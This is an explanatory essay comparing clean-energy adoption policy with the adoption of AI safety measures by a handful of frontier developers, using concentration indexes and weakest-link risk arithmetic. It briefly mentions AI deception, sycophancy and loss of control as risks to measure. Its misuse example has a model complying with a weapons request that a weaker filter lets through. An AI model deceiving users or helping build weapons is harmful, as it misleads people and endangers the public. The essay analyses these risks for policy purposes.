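# Clean energy adopted by millions, AI safety decided by a few developers: which innovation policies carry over

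## How clean energy spread, and the case for copying it in AI

Innovation policy is public policy that influences which technologies people invent and adopt. Governments have used it extensively in clean energy. They fund laboratories that work on better solar cells, give households rebates on rooftop panels, and require electricity companies to buy a share of their power from wind and solar. Each of these is a policy lever, a public intervention that aims to change what people invent or adopt.

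AI raises a similar problem. An AI system can do harm, for example by helping someone build a weapon, and researchers have developed safety measures that lower the risk, such as filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring of a model's behavior, and tests by outsiders before a model goes on sale. A safety measure helps only if someone adopts it, which means putting it into regular use and keeping it there. For the most capable systems, that choice belongs to frontier developers, the few companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

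In 2026, an AI researcher and an energy-policy researcher separately proposed that AI policy should learn from energy and climate policy. How far those lessons apply to AI depends on how clean energy spread.

### How a solar panel displaces coal

Electricity from a solar panel runs a refrigerator as well as electricity from a coal plant. When a household puts panels on its roof, it buys less power from the grid, coal and gas plants generate less, and emissions fall a little. The household does not have to care about the climate. It only has to find panels a better deal than grid power, so policy can work by improving that deal without changing people's motives.

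Purchases also encourage further purchases, because manufacturers' costs fall as they gain experience. This is usually described by Wright's law, or the experience curve, under which each doubling of cumulative production cuts the unit cost by roughly the same percentage. If the cut is 20 per cent, ten doublings bring the cost down to about 11 per cent of its starting level. Every early buyer therefore helps lower the price for later ones, and at some point the clean product becomes cheaper than the dirty one without any help.

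### Two market failures, and two kinds of policy

Markets on their own deliver too little clean technology. Jaffe, Newell and Stavins gave the standard explanation in *A Tale of Two Market Failures* (2004; journal version in *Ecological Economics*, 2005).

One failure is unpriced pollution. A factory owner pays for labour and steel, and so has a reason not to waste them, but pays nothing for the harm the factory's smoke does to people downwind. Economists call this an externality, an effect that falls on someone other than the party who controls it. A coal plant that pays nothing for its emissions can sell electricity for less than it costs society, and solar power has to compete with that price.

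The other failure concerns knowledge, and here the externality is a benefit. A firm that works out how to make a better solar cell cannot stop rivals from learning from it. Patents protect the firm imperfectly, and competition usually forces it to sell at a price that leaves buyers with part of the value. Jaffe and colleagues write that the inventor's reward is always a fraction of what the invention is worth to society, sometimes a very small one. Firms do too little research because of these knowledge spillovers, the benefits that others get from a firm's research or experience without paying for them. Some research only takes business from a competitor, and firms could in principle do too much of it, but the evidence that Jaffe and colleagues cite suggests that the spillovers dominate.

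Clean technology suffers from both failures, so Jaffe and colleagues call it "doubly underprovided by markets". They also separate innovation, which turns an idea into a product, from adoption, in which the product gradually replaces older ones. Adoption also has spillovers. Rival manufacturers pick up some of the know-how that comes with production, and buyers learn from other buyers. For example, a family that sees solar panels working on a neighbour's roof may stop worrying about whether they work. Poor information slows adoption further. A landlord who would pay for better insulation while the tenant pays the heating bill has little reason to install it.

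Technology-push policy pays for research and development to address the knowledge problem. Demand-pull policy enlarges or guarantees the market for a technology, for example through a rebate or a carbon price, which makes polluting alternatives more expensive. A writer in the environmental magazine Grist argues that two market failures require two policy instruments, citing studies by Carolyn Fischer and Richard Newell and by Stephen Schneider and Lawrence Goulder as evidence that a carbon price combined with research support is more cost-effective than either one alone.

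Jaffe and colleagues, however, expect a direct policy on emissions, such as a tax or a cap with tradable permits, to remain the most important single element, and they warn that technology policy becomes costly when governments use it as a substitute. In *Technology Policy for Energy and the Environment*, the same three economists add that incentive-based policy is more likely than command and control to bring about cost-effective innovation and diffusion. The energy-policy researcher mentioned above, writing in Resources, a magazine on environmental economics, counts carbon prices among the good ideas that the federal government has not adopted, so clean energy in the United States has spread without a national carbon price.

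That history makes the AI analogy tempting. If solar power could win without the ideal policy, perhaps safety measures can too.

### Steinhardt's argument for copying it

The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt makes the most developed form of the case in his essay *Building Technology to Drive AI Governance* (Steinhardt, 2026). He published it on his blog, Bounded Regret, no later than 23 February 2026, when Clark (2026) discussed it in *Import AI 446*. Steinhardt is an assistant professor at Berkeley and, according to his profile at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, the founder and chief executive of Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that builds tools for understanding AI systems. He is open about recommending the sort of work his own organisation does.

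He starts from a position close to a sceptic's. He writes that safety work inside a company does little to change the wider incentives, because without outside pressure it depends on the priorities of leaders who face commercial pressure and a race. He wants technically skilled people to change those incentives by developing better measurement and cheaper oversight.

Measurement makes rules possible. American regulators could set fuel-economy standards for cars because the chassis dynamometer, a machine that simulates road resistance, gave repeatable results. Emissions trading needed continuous measurement of what industrial sites released. Oil and gas operators leaked huge quantities of methane until infrared imaging made the leaks visible from space. Operators now repair major leaks within days of detection, and the European Union requires satellite-verified standards for the fossil fuels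 it imports. In AI, as Steinhardt points out, the EU's AI Act already obliges frontier developers to evaluate their models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and California's SB 53 imposes similar expectations. But there is no reproducible set of tests to support these duties. Developers largely define how to measure their own systems, and outsiders struggle to compare the results.

Published measurements can also influence companies without regulation. Fuel efficiency became a selling point for carmakers once official ratings were standard, and AI companies already compete for the top of Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models. Steinhardt would like to see similar public scores for deception and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

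Falling costs then make good behaviour the default. Once wind and solar became cheap, economic incentives favoured cutting emissions instead of opposing it. Steinhardt hopes for a similar change in the oversight of AI, which is expensive today. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, often spends person-months on a single suite of evaluations, because people have to attempt the same tasks for comparison and analysts have to read through the results by hand. Transluce's tool Docent analyses the behaviour of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own), and Steinhardt reports that it has become cheaper and better with use, much as Wright's law would predict. Secrecy also makes oversight harder, because companies hesitate to show outsiders their models, training data and logs. Steinhardt expects secure hardware and cryptographic proofs to let an auditor check a system without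 taking any of this material away.

In an ideal world, the market would handle the last step. Steinhardt writes that "once evaluation is cheap, market forces and liability concerns handle the rest". Developers want to know whether their systems behave as intended, and customers want assurance. But he concedes that "We don't live in this world yet". A commenter on his essay at the forum LessWrong went further, hoping that falling costs would let markets alone secure large parts of AI safety even if the politics went badly. Clark, who has built measurement teams at the AI company Anthropic, agrees with Steinhardt about measurement but thinks natural incentives may not be enough, and wants more people and more philanthropic money in the field.

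Steinhardt's examples support measurement better than they support this last step. The dynamometer supported a legal standard, and satellite images of methane now support an import rule. He offers pasteurised milk as a clear case of a safe product becoming the cheap default. Its spread began with subsidised milk depots and commercial investment, yet he credits the fall in typhoid outbreaks to mandatory standards. Among his examples, the market did most to complete the spread of wind and solar power, but these, unlike AI safety measures, are substitutes for an existing product. A solar panel can become cheaper than the coal power it replaces, and then people buy it to save money.

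Unlike clean energy, an AI safety measure does not replace something the buyer already pays for. The closest equivalent in energy is the scrubber, a device that cleans a power plant's exhaust. Jaffe and colleagues use it to illustrate the cost of environmental policy, since a plant with a scrubber gets less electricity out of the same fuel. Even if scrubbers become very cheap, a plant owner who faces no rule and no price on pollution does better without one. An outside test of an AI model is a little more attractive, because the developer learns something from it. But the test still has to be justified by the value of what the developer learns and the reassurance it gives customers, and a lower fee increases neither.

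### A household with a quote, a developer with a release date

Suppose a household is quoted $20,000 for rooftop solar panels that would save it $1,400 a year (the figures in this example and the next are invented). The panels would take a little over fourteen years to pay for themselves, and the family won't buy anything that takes longer than twelve. At $16,800, the panels would take exactly twelve years, and the family would be undecided. Either a $3,200 rebate or a 16 per cent fall in the price of panels would bring the cost down to that point.

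This family is a marginal adopter, a buyer so close to indifferent that a small change in price or information changes the decision. Clean energy policy works because there are always more such buyers. Suppose that 10,000 households hold quotes, and that the price exceeds what each would pay by amounts spread evenly between $0 and $10,000. A $1,000 rebate would then persuade about 1,000 of them to buy, and a $2,000 rebate about 2,000. The government does not need to know which households will respond. If it sets the rebate too low, it gets fewer panels than it wanted and can raise the amount the next year.

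Now suppose a frontier developer has finished a model, and an outside evaluator asks for three weeks with it before release. An outside evaluator is an organisation independent of the developer that tests its models or checks its safety practices. The test would cost $1 million. The developer expects the new model to bring in an extra $30 million a week, and a rival is about to launch something comparable. Waiting three weeks would therefore cost $90 million, plus the revenue from any customers who sign with the rival in the meantime. If the evaluator finds a problem, the delay may grow to ten weeks.

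If a government paid the whole fee, the developer's cost would fall only from $91 million to $90 million. The rebate that decided the household's choice has little effect here, because the fee was never the obstacle. The size of the gap also differs between companies, and with so few of them, a modest subsidy may not persuade any. A policy that persuades a tenth of all households has no counterpart in a market where only a few companies each make a yes-or-no decision.

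Steinhardt's programme does better than the rebate in this example. Cheap evaluation would probably also be fast, and if automation cut the three weeks to three days, the cost of waiting would drop from $90 million to about $13 million. That could change a close decision, but the developer would still need a reason to give up $13 million, and much of the benefit of a careful test goes to people who will never be its customers. This is the same problem as the unpriced pollution in the earlier example. The researcher writing in Resources goes further, arguing that without federal governance no company has an incentive to slow down, and that executives, however well-intentioned, should not be the ones to decide whether to release technology that could upend modern life.

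A further difficulty with the experience curve is that costs fall with volume, and volume comes from many buyers. Steinhardt observes that the mass market for evaluation concentrates on toxic language, factual errors and legal compliance, while demand for tests of subtler failures, such as deception over a long task, is "growing but still emerging". So evaluators are getting practice at the tests with a large market, but the tests that matter most for frontier risk have few customers. He concludes that people should push on the hard tests now, as early investors did with solar. That is a fair reading of solar's history, but those investors could expect a market of millions, whereas someone who pays for the hard tests today can expect only a few developers as customers, unless smaller companies come to need the same tests.

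Solar power had decades to get cheaper, but AI safety may also have less time. Resources contrasts climate change, whose greatest risks are decades or centuries away, with AI, where some experts warn of catastrophes within several years.

### What a policymaker has to settle, and in what order

AI safety policy could still borrow from clean energy. Research grants do not need many buyers to work, and a public score might work very well on five companies that watch one another closely. The choice of policy depends on facts about the adopters, so anyone who wants a particular safety measure in use should learn those facts before spending anything.

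Whether a clean energy policy would suit AI safety depends first on how many people or companies make the decision, since a subsidy needs many deciders and a negotiated agreement needs few. It also depends on how their decisions combine. Emissions add up, so one reluctant household hardly matters, whereas one reluctant AI developer may undo much of what the others achieve. Finally, it depends on why a company declines. The company may lack the technique, find it too expensive, or fear losing ground to a rival, and money solves only some of these problems.

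With those answers, a policymaker can consider the policies from the gentlest to the most demanding. Grants and tax credits help if the safety measure does not yet exist or does not work well enough. Rebates, guaranteed orders and government purchasing help if it exists and a buyer's money could plausibly change the decision. Ratings cost little but depend on companies caring how they compare with one another. If a company would still decline, a government can require the measure by law. If each company would accept it as long as the others did, the developers can commit to it by agreement, provided someone can check compliance. The policymaker then has to consider developers outside the leading group, whom such an agreement would not cover.

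## Counting who decides in each field

To count deciders, a policymaker has to name a specific decision first. "Adopting solar power" is too vague, since a household, an electricity company and a national government could each claim to do it. "Putting panels on this roof" is better, because one owner decides. Similarly, "making AI safe" has no particular decider, but a specific company chooses whether to release a model before an outside evaluator has tested it.

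The next step is to list everyone who can take that decision and work out each one's share of what the decision controls, such as gigawatts of panels or computing capacity. A count alone misleads when the shares differ. If one company has 80 per cent of a market and ninety-nine others split the rest, the market has a hundred deciders, but persuading the largest settles the decision for 80 per cent of the market.

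Competition economists combine the number of deciders and their shares in the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, or concentration index for short. They square each decider's percentage share and add up the squares. A monopoly scores 100 squared, or 10,000, and a market of many tiny participants scores close to zero. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

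Five equally large developers have 20 per cent each, so their index is five times 20 squared, or 2,000. A million equally large households have 0.0001 per cent each, so their index is 0.01. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the equivalent number of equal-sized deciders, which is five for the developers, a million for the households and about 1.6 for the lopsided market of a hundred companies.

The index only takes account of size, so it does not show how much harm a participant with a tiny share could cause.

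### Solar buyers

The world installed about 698 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity in 2025, according to *Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2026* (2026), an annual count by the International Energy Agency's solar research programme (IEA PVPS). About 410 GW went into centralised plants, the large solar farms that sell to the grid, and 286 GW went into distributed systems, which mostly sit on or near the buildings that use the power.

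If we assume an average of 100 kilowatts per system, a size better suited to a factory roof than a house, 286 GW comes to almost 2.9 million systems in a single year. Home systems are often a tenth of that size or less, so the real number is probably much higher. Large plants involve far fewer decisions. If we assume an average of 50 megawatts, 410 GW would be 8,200 plants, and the number of buyers is smaller still because one company often builds many.

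The total is partly an estimate. IEA PVPS found documentation for 608 GW, and its experts added 90 GW. Of that 90 GW, 65 GW comes from converting the reported output of utility-scale plants, mainly in China, into panel capacity. Most of the uncertainty therefore concerns large plants and does not affect the evidence for millions of small buyers.

Countries can add similar amounts of solar power through very different numbers of decisions. Saudi Arabia added 6.8 GW in 2025, almost all of it centralised, and a few very large projects were enough to put it among the year's ten biggest markets. Pakistan was also in the top ten, which took at least 6.5 GW, but IEA PVPS describes its market as largely distributed. If Pakistan's systems averaged 10 kilowatts, 6.5 GW would mean 650,000 separate purchases. A government official could have met all the main decision-makers in Saudi Arabia, but not in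 Pakistan. Pakistan's panels are also hard to count, and IEA PVPS warns that the reported volumes are uncertain.

Measured concentration also depends on what is counted. One alternative is to count national markets instead of buyers, with the European Union as one market. China installed up to 415 GW in 2025, the EU 65.7 GW, India 55.9 GW and the United States 43.2 GW. The squares of those four percentage shares alone add up to about 3,700, so by this measure solar is much more concentrated than a field of five equal AI developers. That figure is sensible for persuading governments to keep supporting solar power but useless for predicting how households will respond to a rebate.

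### Where clean energy has few deciders

A small group does make some decisions in clean energy. Most of the world's solar panels come from China, and IEA PVPS names Chinese supply as a key factor in the growth of installations elsewhere. A Chinese export restriction would affect nearly every buyer.

China has great power over supply, but no single company does, because the country's manufacturers compete fiercely. They have built so much capacity that the world would have to install about 1,000 GW a year to keep their factories busy. Module prices in China have fallen by more than 60 per cent since early 2023, and the manufacturers' cumulative losses since early 2024 have approached $5 billion.

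A household can choose among many installers, but usually only one local network company can connect its panels to the grid. IEA PVPS reports that permits, grid connections and congestion have replaced the cost of panels as the main obstacles in a growing number of markets. So as panels get cheaper, more of the remaining decisions rest with organisations that face no competition.

A few governments, including Germany's and Japan's, also paid for much of the early market, when solar power was too expensive to spread without help. The world installed only 17 GW in 2010. Total capacity took more than forty years to reach one terawatt (1,000 GW), in 2022, and less than three more to approach three terawatts. Millions of households bought panels, but the prices they can get today are partly the result of those few governments' early spending.

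Clean energy and AI both depend on a few places for their equipment, so the main difference between them is who decides to use it.

### Companies above the legal thresholds

California and New York both define in law which companies count as frontier developers. In both states, a foundation model (a general-purpose model that can serve many applications) is a frontier model if its training takes more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In New York, that figure includes affiliates' revenue, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, so a small laboratory inside a large company can qualify.

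Estimates of how many companies are involved agree fairly well. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the Californian law covers approximately five to eight companies. Carnegie Endowment (2025) estimated that five to ten firms produce frontier systems in the United States. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) argues that international governance could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies.

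These are analysts' judgements, not based on an official list. Brookings also states that no current model meets the 10²⁶ threshold, which would make it hard to explain how any company could be covered. That statement is wrong if the research organisation Epoch AI is right that Grok-3, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, was trained with 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI marks this estimate as high-precision.

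Epoch AI's list of large models provides a check on the analysts' counts. It contains 33 models that probably took at least 10²⁵ operations to train, which is a tenth of the American threshold and the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Twelve developers made them, including ByteDance and Huawei from China, Mistral from France and the Saudi oil company Aramco, as well as the best-known American companies. Only two models have an estimate above 10²⁶, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and Epoch AI calls the second estimate speculative. It gives no estimate for several others, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The list stops at models from mid-2025, so the number above either threshold is certainly higher by now.

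A fixed threshold covers more models every year as computing gets cheaper. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months. But the number of models rises faster than the number of companies, so a count of who decides should be based on companies. The developers on Epoch AI's list average nearly three models each.

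The New York count may soon become more exact. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), the state opened a portal on 10 November 2026 where large developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, must register by 1 January 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that neither the law nor the state's announcement names the companies it covers. If the state publishes the register, it will be the first official count. It could include foreign companies, because the law applies to models that operate in New York wherever the developer has its headquarters. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the design decisions that California still faces as it puts its own law into practice.

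### Shares of computing capacity

The legal thresholds show which companies are in the group but not how large each one is. Computing capacity is a reasonable measure of size, since a developer needs it both to train models and to run them for customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the capacity of five developers at the end of 2025, expressed as the number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, that would provide the same computing power. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of SpaceX.

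| Developer | Capacity used (H100 equivalents) | Share of the five (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4 | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8 | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4 | 377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16.3 | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10.0 | 101 |

The squares add up to an index of about 2,200, the same as for four and a half developers of equal size. Epoch AI is unsure of the individual figures, especially for Google DeepMind, whose capacity could be between about 1 million and 2.5 million. If Google DeepMind were at the top of that range and the others were unchanged, the index would rise only to about 2,450.

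The choice of which developers to include matters more. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) does not yet cover the leading Chinese developers, which have less computing power but compete globally on the quality of their models. Adding three developers with 200,000 each (an invented figure) would lower the index to just under 1,900. The field would still be highly concentrated, and a policymaker would be dealing with eight companies.

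The index falls much further if the field is defined as all AI computing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. On that basis, they would contribute at most about 550 points to the index. The remainder probably goes to smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, and uses that have little to do with frontier AI, such as choosing what people see on social media. A rule for five companies can therefore cover the training of the most capable models and still leave out most of the world's AI computing.

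OpenAI and Anthropic together had roughly 15 to 20 per cent of operational capacity at the end of 2025, and both were growing faster than the industry, so their share may rise. In an illustration that Epoch AI calls naive, two companies that start with 20 per cent and grow a third faster than everyone else reach about 40 per cent in two and a half years and 80 per cent in five.

### Who owns the computers and who makes the chips

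The companies that use this capacity often do not own it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's.

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google held about a quarter and all Chinese companies together just over 5 per cent, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad, so it is probably too low. Since Meta held about a tenth, the squares of the five owners' percentage shares must add up to at least 1,150 or so, however Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle divide the rest.

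Some developers also rent computing power from their rivals. Google supplies it to Anthropic while competing with it, and SpaceXAI has agreed to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data centre and part of a second one for up to $15 billion a year. This gives the owners some influence over safety. A cloud company could refuse to serve a developer that lacks a particular safety measure, although it would be turning away one of its largest customers.

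Chip supply is even more concentrated. Epoch AI's ownership figures cover chips from only five companies (Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon). Google's own chips provide almost 4 million of its roughly 5 million H100 equivalents. Nvidia's top four or five customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, according to company disclosures that Epoch AI uses. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. For example, only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the finest circuits on chips. Belfield contrasts this with the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control, each of which has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

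Solar manufacturing has a similar geography to chipmaking, but panel makers have too much capacity and keep cutting their prices. The price of renting AI chips, by contrast, rose by about 30 per cent in the early months of 2026 because supply was tight. A solar buyer who dislikes one manufacturer's terms can go to another, but an AI developer often can't. That makes chips a promising point of control for governments. Belfield's proposals depend on this control, and would make access to advanced chips conditional on accepting oversight. He says his case would be weaker if developers found ways to train frontier models with much less computing, or to spread training across many small sites, because more companies could then train them.

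### Which decisions a handful of companies controls

Inside each developer, a few people make the safety decisions. The board appoints and can replace the chief executive, who usually makes the final decision on releasing a model. Research leads choose what to train and how much computing a safety project gets, while safety leads run the tests and advise on whether the results are good enough. At Google and Meta, the parent company also decides how to divide its computing between the AI laboratory and the rest of the business.

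The balance between these people varies from company to company, and outsiders seldom see how it works in practice. New York will require the largest developers to publish an account of their internal governance. The National Law Review advises companies to involve model safety, engineering, security and legal staff, along with designated managers, in preparing the required safety framework (a developer's published policy on the dangers it tests for and how it will respond). If ten people have a real say at each of the five developers, then fifty people, few enough for a minister to meet in a week, decide whether a safety measure reaches most frontier AI.

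"A handful" best describes who decides on training, because only companies with enormous computing capacity can train a frontier model. In 2024, Belfield expected each of them to do so only once or twice a year. Even if the pace has since increased, there are dozens of these decisions, compared with millions of decisions to install rooftop solar.

Developers also decide how to use a model inside the company, perhaps months before any customer sees it. Buyers and cloud customers have no say at that stage. New York treats internal use as a separate source of danger and will require large developers to summarise every three months their assessments of the catastrophic risk it poses.

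Release involves more companies. Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell access to other developers' models through their own cloud services. OpenAI gets a share of the revenue from its models on Microsoft's service but does not control the computers that run them. Those computers may add around 25 per cent to OpenAI's total computing. If a safety measure involves monitoring for suspicious requests, the cloud company may have to adopt it too. A developer that releases an open-weight model has even less control, since anyone who downloads it can run it without the developer's monitoring.

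Customers also make decisions about AI safety when they choose how to use a model. When OpenAI builds a filter into its own service, one decision covers around a billion users, which is a great advantage of having few deciders. But a developer cannot decide whether a hospital has a doctor check the model's advice, or whether a firm lets an AI agent make payments without a person's approval. Thousands of organisations make those choices separately, and New York's developer requirements do not apply to a business merely because it buys an ordinary AI application. The methods of clean energy policy fit these choices much better. If a government subsidised software that holds an agent's payments until an employee approves them, some firms would buy it only because of the subsidy, just as some households with a solar quote install panels only because of one.

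## How separate choices add up to a total risk

If only four of five developers adopt a safety measure, the public may get most of the protection that all five would provide, or hardly any, depending on how the developers' risks combine.

Economists also study how separate contributions combine to supply public goods. A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they helped pay for it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. A stable climate is a public good, and so is a low risk of an AI catastrophe. *Global Public Goods* (Buchholz and Sandler, 2021) lists the way contributions combine as one of the four properties that affect how well the world supplies such goods.

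### Sums, weakest links and best efforts

Economists traditionally assumed that contributions to a public good simply add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that some combine in other ways.

In an additive problem, the total is the sum of what everyone does. Slides from the United Nations Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA, 2023) give limiting greenhouse gas emissions as an example.

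In a weakest-link problem, the outcome depends mostly on whoever does least. *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology* retells Hirshleifer's example of an island that relies on dykes to keep out the sea. The lowest dyke sets the level of protection, however high the others are. Eradicating an infectious disease such as smallpox or polio is similar, since a virus that survives in one country can spread back to the others.

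In a best-effort problem, only the largest contribution counts. If one country can deflect an asteroid, a weaker attempt by another adds nothing. Barrett (*Why cooperate?*, 2007) applies the same three categories to problems between states and notes that one country or a small group can supply a best-effort good without the others.

The categories differ in how much they tempt people to let others do the work. Hirshleifer showed that people come closest to contributing what the community needs when the weakest link decides the outcome, less close when contributions add up, and fall furthest short when the best effort decides it. An islander who neglects a dyke floods along with the neighbours, whereas everyone can hope that someone else will deal with an asteroid. Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) strongly confirmed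 these predictions in experiments where participants contributed in turn.

In a weakest-link problem, nobody gains by building higher than the lowest dyke, so a group can still get stuck at a low level as well as a high one. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, considers the highest of these levels the natural outcome, and shows that two parties reach it if one acts first and the other can see what it did. Varian also shows that when the parties differ in how burdensome they find the effort, a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as more of them join, because a larger group is more likely to include someone very reluctant. Having few adopters is therefore an advantage here. If each developer had a 5 per cent chance of being extremely reluctant, the chance of having at least one would be 23 per cent in a group of five and over 99 per cent in a group of a hundred.

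The same safety measure can belong to different categories at different stages. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, class a technical breakthrough, such as a better way of proving that software behaves as specified, as a best-effort problem, because everyone can use it once one team has found it. They class developing shared assessment standards as an additive problem, and basic safety and monitoring wherever developers work as a weakest-link problem. Adopting a breakthrough could be either additive or weakest-link.

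### Seventy per cent of the panels, 70 per cent of the gain

Suppose each of 10,000 households would prevent two tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by installing solar panels. If 7,000 install them, they prevent 14,000 of a possible 20,000 tonnes, so 70 per cent of the households achieve 70 per cent of the gain. Carbon dioxide mixes through the atmosphere, so it does not matter which households install the panels. When some households install them, the others do not burn much more coal in response.

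Clean energy policy leaves room for error, because a rebate that misses the most reluctant 30 per cent of households still achieves most of what it could have.

### Five developers and one refusal

Now take five frontier developers, each with a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. These figures, like the others in this example, are invented to show how the calculation works. Each developer has a 98 per cent chance of getting through the year safely. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that all five do so is 0.98 multiplied by itself five times, or 90.4 per cent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is the remaining 9.6 per cent. In general, where p is each developer's own risk,

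total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₅)

A safety measure then becomes available that cuts a developer's risk to 0.2 per cent. The table shows the total risk as the developers adopt it one by one. In the last column, the developer that adopts it last starts with a risk of 10 per cent instead of 2 per cent.

| Developers that have adopted | Total risk if all start at 2% | Total risk if the last to adopt starts at 10% |
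|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6% | 17.0% |
| 1 | 7.9% | 15.5% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 13.9% |
| 3 | 4.5% | 12.3% |
| 4 | 2.8% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

When the developers are alike, the measure can remove 8.6 percentage points of risk, and the first four of the five developers to adopt it remove 6.8 of those points, or about 79 per cent. The gain is therefore almost proportional to the number of adopters, as it is with the solar panels, so having few adopters does not by itself create a weakest-link problem.

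The result is different when the developer that refuses is riskier than the others. If all five adopted the measure, it would cut the total risk by 16 percentage points, but adoption by the other four cuts it by only 6.3 points, or about 39 per cent of that. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the developer that refused. If that developer alone had adopted the measure, the total would have fallen from 17.0 to 7.9 per cent, a larger reduction than the other four achieve together.

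Strictly speaking, this is still a sum, but some contributions count for more than others. The UN DESA slides list the "weighted sum" as a separate category. In practice, a policymaker facing a very risky holdout has a weakest-link problem and should start with that developer. Identifying it may be hard, given Steinhardt's complaint that outsiders struggle to compare developers' test results. Computing capacity is a poor substitute for those results, since the largest developer may not be the most dangerous. But a developer that refuses one safety measure may well have neglected others, so the holdout could easily be riskier than average.

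### When customers and attackers move to the holdout

So far the holdout's risk has stayed the same while the other developers adopted a safety measure. But the measure may make their products slower or more likely to refuse requests, and some customers may then switch to the holdout. The extra use can create more chances for something to go wrong and bring in more money to build the holdout's next model.

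If all five developers again start at 2 per cent and the switch doubles the holdout's risk to 4 per cent, the total risk after four adoptions is 4.8 per cent instead of 2.8 per cent. The four adopters then remove about 56 per cent of the removable risk instead of 79 per cent. The holdout's risk would have to reach about 8.9 per cent, more than four times its starting level, to cancel the benefit completely. Blomquist and colleagues warn of a related movement they call regulatory flight, in which developers move their activities to places with lighter rules.

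Malicious users have an even stronger reason to move. Someone who wants an AI model's help to build a weapon can try several models and needs only one to comply. In an extreme case, where one such person is the entire danger and any request that gets past a strong filter would also get past a weak one, the total risk equals the risk at the least protected developer. It is 2 per cent before anyone adopts a better filter, and still 2 per cent after four of the five developers have done so, because the person goes to the fifth. Varian compares a weakest-link system to a city wall of uneven height, and an attacker who can choose where to climb will look for the lowest point.

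Real attackers know less than this one and may give up sooner, so better filters at four developers would usually do some good. Still, whether benefits add up across developers depends partly on the safety measure. A measure that stops a developer from losing control of its own systems works whatever its rivals do, so its benefits roughly add up. A misuse filter's value depends much more on whether the other developers have one.

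### What two economic models assume

Two recent models of competing AI companies combine risk in different ways, and they differ on how much one company's restraint helps. Both concern the speed of AI development, not the adoption of a particular safety measure.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds together the risks from each company. In its main scenario, three companies race through a period in which AI takes over more and more AI research, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research would lower that chance to 6 per cent. If one company adopted the same limit alone, the chance would fall to 57 per cent, a reduction 27 per cent as large as that from the common limit. The shares are similar for milder limits, at 28 and 30 per cent.

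If only one company in three adopts, it brings less than a third of the benefit because the risks are so large. Three companies with a risk of about 37 per cent each produce a total risk of 75 per cent. If one of them cut its risk to 2 per cent and the others changed nothing, the formula above would still give a total of 61 per cent, because either of the others could easily cause a catastrophe on its own. Gan's figure is a little lower only because the rivals slow down in response. Risks roughly add up when they are 2 per cent each but overlap heavily at 37 per cent, so the last companies to adopt then reduce the total by more than the first.

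Gan takes the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats it as the top of a range. The figures are illustrative, not estimates of the danger from any real company.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models the risk from two companies as depending only on the more advanced one. The model has a safety threshold that rises steadily as research and institutions improve. There is no danger while the leader's capabilities are below this threshold, and once they pass it, the danger grows with their distance above it. Slowing the company behind therefore brings no immediate benefit, and slowing the leader helps only until the other company overtakes it.

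In this model, one company's restraint could matter a great deal or not at all, depending on whether it is ahead, so counting adopters would be misleading. Its assumption suits dangers that come only from the newest capabilities, while Gan's suits dangers that every company creates with its own systems.

### Five coin tosses

The outcome is also hard to predict when there are few potential adopters. If each one independently has a 50 per cent chance of adopting, half will adopt on average, whether there are five or a million. The standard deviation, which measures how far the actual share tends to stray from that average, is √(0.25/n), where n is the number of potential adopters. With a million households it is 0.05 percentage points, so the share that adopts will almost certainly lie between 49.8 and 50.2 per cent. With five developers it is 22 percentage points.

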